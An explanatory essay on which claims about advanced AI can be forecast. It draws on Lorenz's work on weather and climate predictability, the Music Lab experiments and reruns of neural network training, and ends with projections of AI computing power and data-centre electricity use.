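# Which claims about the future of advanced AI can be forecast, and which cannot

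## What can and cannot be predicted about weather and climate?

Predictability is the extent to which people can infer a system's future from what they know of its present. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where forecasts range from next year's supply of computing power to whether humans will eventually lose control of the world. Atmospheric scientists have studied predictability for decades. They can say how often it rains in London in a typical June, and a good deal about how a rise in carbon dioxide would change such statistics, but not whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Much of their explanation for this difference comes from Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who set it out in papers and talks between 1963 and 1975.

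### Sensitivity to starting conditions

In 1961 Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a run of a simple computer model of the weather. National Geographic (2025) recounts that he typed in .506 where the machine had held .506127, left it running, and came back to a completely different forecast. Two years later Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reproduced this behaviour with only three equations:

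dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

The equations describe, in very simplified form, a layer of fluid heated from below. X measures how vigorously the fluid turns over, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease from bottom to top. The equations contain no randomness, so the values of X, Y and Z at one instant determine all later values.

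The state of the fluid can be represented as a point in three-dimensional space, and its history as the path of that point, called its trajectory. Lorenz started the point close to the state of no motion. It soon began to spiral outwards around a state of steady circulation at roughly (−8.5, −8.5, 27). After about 1,650 computation steps it crossed to the other side and began circling the mirror-image state at (8.5, 8.5, 27), in which the fluid turns the other way. From then on it switched between the two spirals at irregular intervals, sometimes after one circuit, sometimes after several.

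Lorenz looked at the highest value that Z reached on each circuit to see why nearly identical starting states diverge. Each peak almost exactly determined the next. He idealised this relation as a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and subtracts the result from 2 if it is above 1. Under this rule, a small difference between two numbers doubles at every step. Two copies of the system that start one millionth apart will differ by about half of the entire range after 19 circuits, and the position of one will no longer help to locate the other.

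The two copies nevertheless stay in the same region. Trajectories that Lorenz started well away from the two spirals soon reached them. This double-lobed shape is the system's attractor, the set of states that its trajectories approach and then stay within. Two runs from almost the same start visit the parts of the attractor in a different order, but over a long enough run both trace the same shape and spend the same share of their time in each part. A forecaster can therefore estimate accurately how often the system occupies each lobe without knowing which one it will occupy at step 5,000.

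In his talk *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) asked whether a butterfly's wingbeat in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He pointed out that a wingbeat that could start a tornado could equally well prevent one. He proposed that over the years tiny disturbances "neither increase nor decrease the frequency" of such events, and may at most change the order in which they occur.

How quickly a forecast fails also depends on where it starts. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with a small ring of possible starting points on the attractor of the 1963 model. The ring does not grow at all in one place, but when it starts almost midway between the lobes, it soon spreads so widely that the forecast is worthless. Weather services therefore run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points and check how far they diverge.

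### How errors grow

In his 1972 talk, Lorenz estimated that small errors in the large features of the weather double in about three days. If a forecast starts with an observation error of E and becomes useless once its error reaches L, it is good for 3 × log₂(L/E) days. When E is one sixteenth of L, that gives 12 days, and each halving of E adds three more. To extend the range by a year, observers would have to shrink their errors by a factor of about 4 × 10³⁶.

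(The doubling does not go on for ever. Growth slackens as errors become large, and it ends when the forecast is no better than a realistic state of the atmosphere picked at random.)

Steady doubling of errors makes long forecasts difficult, but it doesn't set an absolute limit on their range. Lorenz thought that if this were the only difficulty, good forecasts several weeks ahead might eventually be possible. In his account, the limit comes from small-scale motion. Errors in the positions of individual clouds double within hours or less, and once they are sizeable they cause errors in the larger patterns around them. By his 1975 estimate, uncertainty about the small scales produces errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the large scales after a day or so, however well the large scales were first observed. Those errors then double every three days, just as errors present from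 the start would. Halving the errors in the small-scale observations would be a formidable task and would extend the forecast by only a few hours. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day forecasts probably have an absolute limit of a few weeks.

Palmer uses a simple sum to show how a finite limit on weather forecasting can arise. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose a model forecasts well for seven days, and the width of its boxes is then halved. The remaining errors are now at a smaller scale. If errors grow twice as fast each time the scale is halved, the first halving adds three and a half days rather than seven, and the next adds one and three quarters. Even with infinitely many halvings, the total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days. In the three-equation model of 1963, by contrast, reducing the initial error can extend the forecast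 without limit, because the model has no small scales to feed errors into the large ones. Lorenz argued for a finite limit separately, in a technical paper of 1969.

The argument for a finite limit on weather prediction is weaker than its fame suggests. Lorenz called the spread of errors from small scales to large "less firmly established" than his other results, and Palmer notes that nobody knows whether the limit is a rigorous property of the equations of fluid motion. The claim that a butterfly's wingbeat could affect the weather in Texas is weaker still. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue in *Butterfly effects* that friction between molecules damps out such a small disturbance long before it could matter there, though they treat that as a separate question from sensitivity to starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*,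 trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues rather than to Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days and extrapolated the limit from that rate.

### Skill beyond 30 days, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim, whose study first circulated in 2025, also tested the limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning forecasting model trained on a reconstruction of global weather from 1979 to 2015. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can work backwards from a forecast error to the change in the starting state that would have reduced it. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state slightly, and repeated this many times while gradually lengthening the forecast.

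The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, optimised over 32 days, stayed useful by the customary standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill to day 33. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the ordinary uncertainty in such data. Vonich and Hakim infer that the atmosphere is predictable for at least this long at large scales, and that fast-growing small errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

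Another possible explanation is that the adjusted starting states partly make up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a second machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement was far smaller, peaking at 21% on day four. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone, adjusted the model instead, and obtained similar gains. A better forecast therefore does not show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, the gap between the two models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%. This suggests that the original adjustments partly corrected real errors in the starting state and partly compensated for faults in the model.

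Machine-learning models may also be unusually easy to steer in this way. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that tiny errors do not grow rapidly in these models as they do in physics-based ones, and traces this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. In a test on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks given only the slow variables, at coarse intervals, forecast them well. Networks given the full data developed something like the butterfly effect, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather shows the same pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time has forecast skill for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that advances one hour at a time. On this reading, the models have learned how small scales affect large ones on average, without the errors that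 small scales introduce.

Lorenz said in 1972 that the matter would be settled by a forecasting scheme that generally gives good results at two weeks or more. Optimisation in hindsight does not qualify, because it needs the later weather as an input, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find the right starting state in real time. The theoretical limit is now in doubt and may well lie beyond two weeks. Even if it were double its traditional length, the weather on a particular day next year would still be far too distant to forecast.

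### Predictions of the first and second kind

*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) defines weather and climate before considering what can still be forecast if the order of events is unpredictable beyond some weeks. Weather is the complete state of the atmosphere at one instant. Climate is a set of statistics, such as averages and frequencies, over an ensemble of many different atmospheric states. If the ensemble included all states over an infinite time, the climate could never change and there would be nothing to predict, so Lorenz let it cover a long but finite period. He saw no single correct length, since students of ice ages need millennia, while decades matter for agriculture.

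In Lorenz's terms, a climatic prediction of the first kind describes how these statistics will change over time, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. A climatic prediction of the second kind describes how the statistics would differ if some condition were different, and Lorenz's example was a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A scientist can work out the effect of a doubling without predicting whether or when it will happen, and without tracking the order in which atmospheric states occur. The result becomes a prediction of the first kind only if someone also forecasts that the carbon dioxide will double.

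Lorenz treated a prediction of the second kind as a fallback. People who expect carbon dioxide to double want to know how the climate of the next century will differ from the present one. That requires a prediction of the first kind, because Lorenz was reasonably certain that the climate would change over a century even if carbon dioxide stayed constant. Without the skill to make one, he wrote, "we might have to settle for a prediction of the second kind."

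Carbon dioxide is in this case a forcing, an outside influence that changes a system's statistics. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* (Brayshaw, 2018) demonstrates the effect of a forcing with the 1963 model. An uncertainty of 1 unit in two of the variables can grow to about 30 units, which is most of the width of the attractor, so the path is hard to predict. But adding a small constant forcing to the equations shifts the whole attractor and changes how often different values occur, and anyone can calculate this change by running the model with and without the forcing. A larger shift is easier to distinguish from the system's own variability.

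Both of Lorenz's kinds of prediction concerned climate. Later writers extended the first kind to include weather, and Brayshaw uses tomorrow's forecast as an example because it also starts from the present state. This wider sense has become common and is more useful outside meteorology. In this sense, a prediction of the first kind starts from the present state and forecasts what will happen and when. A prediction of the second kind forecasts how a system's statistics would differ if an outside condition changed, but not whether that condition will change.

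A prediction of the second kind is not limited by the growth of small errors, but it needs a model that remains correct in conditions nobody has observed. Lorenz warned that a formula that fits all standard weather measurements well may be quite wrong about a glacial climate, because those measurements come from a warm interval between ice ages.

### Slow variables and multiple climates

Some forecasts of the first kind reach past the limit for weather. Lorenz argued that their range depends on how slowly large errors approach their maximum, and has little to do with how fast small errors grow. A part of the system that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature, can slow the growth of large errors. Suppose that one pattern of warm and cool water goes with one ensemble of weather, and a second pattern with another. A forecaster who knows which pattern will prevail in three months cannot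 say which days will be stormy, but can predict the average of the matching ensemble instead of the long-term average, and will on the whole do better. This works for as long as the sea-surface pattern is itself predictable. If the pattern changes slowly enough, the forecaster can simply assume that it will persist.

A seasonal forecast therefore combines both kinds of prediction, as Brayshaw explains. Forecasters predict the course of the ocean from its present state, which is a prediction of the first kind, and then predict the statistics of the weather above it given that course, which is a prediction of the second kind. Ice sheets change even more slowly than the ocean, and Lorenz remarked that a forecast that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now would almost certainly be excellent. In practice, weather varies much more within each ensemble than the ensemble averages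 differ from one another, so small samples can easily mislead.

Long-range climate prediction may also depend on whether physical laws determine a unique climate. Lorenz questioned this common assumption in a 1968 paper, whose abstract is reproduced in Science of Doom's *Ghosts of Climates Past* (2013). In a transitive system, the laws do determine a unique climate, because the statistics over infinite time are the same whatever the starting state. An intransitive system has two or more possible sets of long-run statistics, and which one lasts forever may be a matter of chance. Lorenz knew of examples of both from laboratory experiments with water in a rotating pan. An almost intransitive system is a transitive one that can keep one set of statistics for a very long time before changing to another. Some scientists had conjectured that the Earth behaves this way, switching between glacial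 and interglacial climates.

In 1975 Lorenz did not know which description fitted the Earth. By 1990, in *Can chaos and intransitivity lead to interannual variability?*, he thought full intransitivity unlikely. He reasoned that even if a summer circulation could last forever under permanent summer heating, the arrival of autumn would break it up, and a different one might form the next year.

Lorenz concluded from slow variables and almost intransitive behaviour that the easier a climate is to predict in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. Suppose an imaginary planet alternates between about a thousand warm years and about a thousand cold ones. Early in a warm spell, its inhabitants can predict with confidence that the next century will be warm. But because warm spells last so long, that century is a poor sample of the planet's climate as a whole. Suppose a researcher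 then simulates one century with the present level of carbon dioxide and one with twice as much. If both stay warm, the researcher learns only about the warm regime. If one happens to slip into the cold regime, the researcher may wrongly attribute the change to carbon dioxide.

The solution is to simulate a period longer than the range over which predictions of the first kind succeed. In 1975 this was impractical with the best models, which ran at most about a hundred times faster than real time, so simulating a thousand years would have taken a decade of computing. Lorenz suggested holding slow variables such as sea-surface temperature fixed, unless carbon dioxide affects the climate through them. He saw no comparably easy way to remove almost intransitive behaviour.

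### When the forcing keeps changing

Lorenz's definition of climate works if the statistics stay roughly constant for a while, which they never do when carbon dioxide is rising steadily. Drótos and Bódai point out in *On defining climate by means of an ensemble* that averages over time then need not describe the climate at any particular moment. A thirty-year average during rapid warming mixes cooler early years with warmer later ones, and the variation around it reflects the trend as well as the weather.

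Drótos and Bódai instead propose defining the climate of a given year across many parallel runs that share the same history of forcing but start from different states. They illustrate this with a global model of moderate complexity, which has about 100,000 variables. Carbon dioxide stays at 360 parts per million until model year 600 and then rises by 3.6 parts per million each year. At year 610 they take 192 copies of the simulated Earth and change the surface pressure in each by about a thousandth of a hectopascal, too little for standard instruments to detect. By year 694, when carbon dioxide has nearly doubled, the annual temperature at a chosen spot in the southern Pacific differs between copies, and nobody could have predicted in year 610 which value would occur. As a first approximation, they propose calling the distribution of the 192 values the climate of that spot in that year.

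For this to work, the distribution must not depend on how the researchers chose to start the runs. Otherwise each research group would have what Drótos and Bódai call a "personal climate". They test this by comparing the 192 runs with a second set that began centuries earlier. After a time the averages of the two sets practically coincide, so the choice of start no longer matters. In the real climate system that convergence may take a few decades for the faster parts and centuries for the slowest, so they refine the definition to make the distribution conditional on the present state of the slow parts, such as the deep ocean. If the slow parts switch between regimes, there may be no unique distribution. Observers of the real Earth see only one run, so they can estimate the rest of the distribution only with models, and any error in the form of the models carries over into the estimate.

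## Does AI development behave like the atmosphere?

Chaotic details do not by themselves make a system's statistics predictable. Climate scientists have four further advantages. They know physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that hold even in climates nobody has observed. They have a long record against which to check their models. They can measure the main forcing, carbon dioxide, directly. And the atmosphere does not react to forecasts: rain is no likelier because a weather service has announced it. (People may react to a climate forecast by burning less coal, but that changes the forcing rather than the atmosphere's response to it.)

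AI researchers have weaker versions of the first three. They have scaling laws instead of physical laws. These are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that estimate a model's prediction error from its size, the amount of training data and the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of AI that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They find predictive signal in scaling laws and in trends in computing power and investment. But energy conservation would hold even in an ice age, while no comparable principle guarantees that a scaling law fitted to past models will hold for one a thousand times larger.

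The record of AI development is short, and the tests used to measure it keep changing. A climatologist can compare a temperature from 1950 with one from today, but Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best models then score close to the maximum, and researchers need a new test. The field also lacks resolved forecasts, those whose outcomes are known, so there is little basis for judging its forecasters.

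Computing power is AI's nearest equivalent to carbon dioxide. Researchers can measure it, and it drives progress in AI, but that progress also drives computing power, because companies buy more chips when AI models earn money or impress investors. A forecaster can treat computing power as given for a year or two, while chips already on order arrive, but has to predict it too when forecasting ten years ahead.

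The fourth advantage is missing altogether, because investors, researchers and governments read forecasts about AI and act on them.

### A market run eight times

Climate forecasting also relies on a pattern that repeats from run to run while the details vary. Nobody can rerun the history of AI to look for such a pattern, but sociologists have run a small market several times over. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split at random into eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song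 started with zero downloads in every world.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. The second time, participants who saw download counts got a single column with the most popular song at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

In both experiments, downloads were spread more unequally across songs in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. Inequality was measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. Inequality was greater in the second experiment than in the first.

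Different songs won in different worlds. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in market share between two worlds over all 28 pairs of worlds. The average difference was larger than the one between random halves of the independent group, and it grew when the counts became more prominent. A song's quality, measured by its popularity among independent listeners, only partly determined its success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

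Someone who knew these results could not name the winner in a ninth world, but they could predict with some confidence that downloads would be more unequal there than among independent listeners, and that a more prominent display would increase the inequality. The forecast about the display is a prediction of the second kind.

Music Lab shows that a social process can combine a repeatable pattern with unpredictable winners, but not that AI development is such a process. The 48 songs stayed the same throughout, whereas AI companies keep changing their products. Salganik and colleagues warned that their market was unlike real ones, and expected social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory. If customers, investors and researchers in AI also follow one another's choices, it may be easier to forecast that a few companies will dominate than which ones. The experiment makes this plausible,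 but evidence for it would have to come from the AI industry.

### Small changes in training

Researchers can also rerun a small part of AI development, the training of a single network. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify small pictures. They copied a network, slightly altered the copy's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained both versions on the same data in the same order. They removed all other randomness, so any later difference between the two had to come from that alteration.

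Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the two networks to different solutions. To check that the solutions differed, the researchers blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each blend. If the networks had found essentially the same solution, the blends would have worked about as well as the originals, but their error was much higher. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's did not reduce this error, which suggests that the two had learned to process the pictures differently rather than storing the same solution in a different order. Their internal responses to the same pictures also differed.

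This sensitivity faded quickly. The same alteration had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large changes mattered. Networks already trained on another task were also far more stable, although longer initial training made some language models less stable in the next stage.

Kwok and colleagues chose the length of training so that networks would reach similar performance, so the two networks' roughly equal performance is not evidence that performance is predictable in general. The experiment therefore can't show that performance is like the climate and weights are like the weather. The differences between the networks also did not grow exponentially, as small errors do in Lorenz's model. The study does show that tiny causes can have lasting effects inside a neural network, and that how much they matter depends heavily on when they occur.

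### Many routes to one outcome

Early downloads in Music Lab steered later ones, so the result depended on what happened along the way. Other outcomes depend on this much less, and the writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that most technologies are among them. A technology fails only if every alternative fails, because engineers can replace a part that doesn't work, do without it, or switch to another design. A sceptic typically considers one design, finds a part that is unlikely to work, and concludes that the technology will fail. Someone could have correctly told the Wright brothers that their machine would never fly like a bird, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that people would never fly.

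A technology's chance of success depends on whether it has several alternative routes or several necessary steps. If it has ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it has one route with ten necessary steps, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all of them work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A forecaster who mistakes the first situation for the second can be badly wrong even if the estimate for each part is good.

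The chance of success depends on whether the routes are independent. If all ten need the same scarce material, it may be little better than 10%. Gwern accepts that a step-by-step objection is valid when a law of physics rules out the goal, or when every known route passes through the same bottleneck. One of his examples is selecting human embryos over many generations in a laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, probably by a single workable procedure. Writing a whole genome from scratch can use any of several chemical methods, so Gwern expects it to come first even though embryo selection has a head start.

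Most of the argument's examples, such as the Apollo programme and Edison's light bulb, are successes, so they cannot show how often technologies with many possible routes fail anyway. The argument is also little help in predicting timing. Gwern suggests extrapolating a trend by 20 years and calls this "a minor error of timing", but a government planning for the next five years needs more precision.

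Simultaneous discovery is more direct evidence that an outcome does not depend on one person or group. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, so mathematics would presumably have had it even if one of them had not. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a case from July 2026 in which two teams submitted solutions to the same open problem in quantum encryption three hours apart. Neither team knew of the other, but both had used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Both had also heard about the problem at the same talk earlier that month, according to UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*.

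If the second team succeeded because it heard of the first team's success, removing the first team might have prevented both discoveries. If the overlap instead came from a shared cause, such as a common model or literature, either team would have succeeded without the other, so the outcome does not depend on which of them acts. It still depends on the shared cause, and without GPT-5.6 or the talk there might have been no solution that month.

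Three months later, AI systems at two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the hypothesis stated that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Both systems found an algorithm whose exponent grows only as fast as n × log log n / √(log n). The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is.

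Both systems found their algorithms on 16 October 2026, and the companies announced them on 26 October, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Neither announcement can therefore have prompted the other discovery. Anthropic says that its model had no human input. The two running times are identical, which may mean that the systems took similar routes, though different methods can also run into the same limit. Both systems could draw on the same decades of published research, and that counts as a shared cause. (Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, but they had the first ones to work from.)

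Rumours are harder to rule out. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges. It eventually used about 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars. Its announcement came 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced solutions to closely related problems, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used the other team's prompt or proofs. Even if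 OpenAI found its proof independently, a rumour had influenced its decision to look for one. We cannot tell from the matching dates in October whether a rumour also influenced the work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The hypothesis would probably have been disproved in late 2026 even if one of the two companies had not existed, but that does not mean anyone could have forecast it. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger one. Even an outcome that doesn't depend on who acts can surprise forecasters, because they may not know it is possible. Nearly simultaneous discoveries also attract more attention than discoveries made by one group alone, so a few striking cases do not show how common they are.

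### Where the comparison breaks down

Outside the laboratory, we can observe only one history. A researcher who had seen only one Music Lab world might have concluded that its top song was bound to win, and Salganik and colleagues note that success in such markets tends to look predictable in retrospect. Explanations of why a particular AI company or method came out ahead have the same problem. Climate scientists address it by running many simulated Earths, using equations they have good reason to trust. Researchers can also run many simulations of AI development, but the results will describe the real world only as well as the assumptions do, and there is much less evidence for checking those assumptions.

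AI development also doesn't settle into a range of conditions that would make past years a guide to the next. Capabilities and spending have been rising, and no future year is likely to resemble 2019. Forecasters therefore need something steadier than the level of capability, such as its rate of growth.

Gwern suggests that a growth rate might last because new technologies replace old ones. Each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but the overall trend can continue if a successor takes over, as transistors did when vacuum tubes could shrink no further. A steady record doesn't guarantee that the next successor will arrive in time. Lorenz's warning about formulas fitted to a warm interval between ice ages also applies, because a growth rate measured while people did nearly all AI research may not hold once AI systems do most of it. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for this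 change, for example by checking whether AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

The greatest difference is that forecasts about AI can change what they predict. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to Music Lab, tested this effect with 12,207 participants by reversing the popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs appeared as hits and hits as failures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole. The OpenAI researchers who began their own attempt after hearing a rumour of success were also acting on a belief about progress.

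A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes a probability f that an AI system will exist by next year, and the forecast attracts funding, so that the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5f. A forecast of 20% is then wrong, because publishing it raises the probability to 30%. A forecast of 40% is right, because the probability after publication is also 40%. But to find that figure, the forecaster needs to know how strongly people will respond, which a weather forecaster doesn't need to know because forecasts don't change the weather.

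Sometimes no published number can be right. Suppose an accident has a 70% chance of happening, and regulators will cut this to 10% if the published figure is above 50%. Any figure above 50% will be too high because the regulators will act, and any other figure will be too low because they won't. The forecaster can instead publish both numbers with their conditions, 70% if the regulators do nothing and 10% if they act. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because they show decision-makers what difference an action would make. These forecasts resemble predictions of the second kind, and they are accurate only if the forecaster understands how the system responds.

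### Five questions to put to a forecast

The comparison with the atmosphere holds for some claims about AI but not others, and the five questions below help to tell which. They combine the evidence above with Lorenz's work, but they are not an established test, and whether they can sort good forecasts from bad ones is unproven.

1. Does the outcome survive small changes in who acts and when? One way to answer is to imagine removing a company, or delaying it by six months. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis probably passes this test. The name of the company that finished first does not.

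2. Do slow variables drive it? A data centre takes years to plan and build, so its present state says something about the next few years, much as sea temperatures do for the coming season. A chief executive can reverse a decision in an afternoon.

3. Does the claim concern an aggregate or a single event? Independent variations partly cancel out in an aggregate. If the results of 100 research groups each vary by 20%, their average varies by only 2%. If all the groups depend on the same chips or copy the same method, their results move together and the average may vary by nearly 20% as well.

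4. Will the present regime last for as long as the forecast covers? A trend is a guide only while the conditions that produced it continue. A careful forecaster says in advance what would end them.

5. Will the forecast alter the outcome? That depends on who is likely to believe it and what they can do about it. A private estimate of next year's chip production will change little. A public warning of an accident may lead someone to prevent it.

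The answers do not add up to a score, because a single event, such as the start of the next ice age, can be easy to forecast if a slow variable is still far from the point where the event would happen, and an aggregate can be impossible to forecast if its regime is about to end. The answers also depend on the claim's wording. "An AI system will solve a major open problem within five years" allows for many problems, companies and dates, while "OpenAI will solve this problem in March" allows for only one of each.

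## How far ahead can computing power and spending be forecast?

Computing power is the part of AI development that can be forecast furthest ahead, because data centres are slow to build. Funding for them can change much faster.

### Current growth rates

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks most of the relevant figures. According to its dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The cost of training has grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because each dollar buys more computing power than it used to.

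Chip supply has grown at about half the rate of training compute. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it rose about sixfold. Extending the 2023 rate for two more years would have predicted 36-fold growth, but it grew only about sixfold over those two years.

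Training compute has grown faster than chip sales for two main reasons. First, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world's total supply has grown. They could do this because, as Epoch AI points out, other companies use much of that supply. Second, training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that on current trends the longest will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

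The computing power needed for a training run can't keep growing faster than the total that the world's AI chips can supply. If a run needs 2% of a year's supply, a run five years later would need 64% at present growth rates.

Electricity use is growing far more slowly, because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity and data centres also run many things other than AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is growth of about 15% a year. The property company JLL expects similar growth in data-centre capacity, from 103 gigawatts to 200 by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*.

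### Why the next two years are largely settled

A gigawatt data centre, which draws as much power as roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Most of the sites that size that will be running in late 2028 are therefore already under construction or close to it, and a forecaster can list them. Epoch AI measures each site's computing power by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

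The equipment for these sites also has long lead times. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) sets out the bottlenecks on a timeline of two to six years. They include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. Companies order these well in advance, under contracts that are expensive to break.

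Lead times set a firmer upper limit on growth than a lower one. Nobody can open a gigawatt site next spring if construction hasn't begun, but an owner can delay or abandon a half-built one.

Total computing power also responds slowly to changes in sales, because it includes chips already in use. If quarterly sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the past twelve months provide about 60% of all the computing power in use (ignoring retired chips). If sales then stayed at their present level, the total would still rise by about 80% over the next year, compared with 150% if sales kept growing at the old rate. A forecaster who doesn't know which will happen can still say that the total in a year will probably be between 1.8 and 2.5 times its present size.

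The size of the largest training run is harder to forecast, because a developer can decide within weeks how many chips to give it. Training runs could also grow without new buildings. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a site equivalent to 1.5 million H100s could perform ten times that many operations in about 100 days.

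### What could slow or stop the build-out

The IEA's projection for 2030 comes from its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), so it depends on what governments now say they will do. It also assumes that companies will not build everything they have announced. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more electricity than the market's entire current peak demand (东方财富网, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026). In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) counts 93 large "AI factories" with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Running at full power all year, these sites would use 438 terawatt-hours, or 85% of the increase the IEA projects for all data centres by 2030.

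The IEA doubts the announced plans mainly because grids need new lines and substations, and because manufacturers of transformers and turbines have more orders than they can fill quickly. Enlit, an energy trade publication, reports that the number of projects is also straining the authorities that have to approve them. Some companies hope to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas, but the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) finds that many of these projects are at an early stage and still face technical and financial hurdles.

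These bottlenecks may make electricity use easier to forecast. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published earlier in 2026, projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, close to the path the agency projected in 2025. The November figure is only about 5% higher, although investment surged in the meantime. The IEA attributes this to shortages that held back construction while demand for AI grew. But successive projections from one agency can agree and still be wrong, and nobody can check these until 2030.

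Financing is a less predictable constraint. The IEA warns that data-centre growth will be sensitive to market sentiment and investors' expected returns. Since 2023, the performance that each dollar spent on AI chips buys has risen by about 49% a year, so spending has to grow by about 68% a year for the computing power sold to keep growing 2.5-fold annually. The largest technology companies are keeping pace for now, as the IEA expects their capital spending to rise 75% in 2026.

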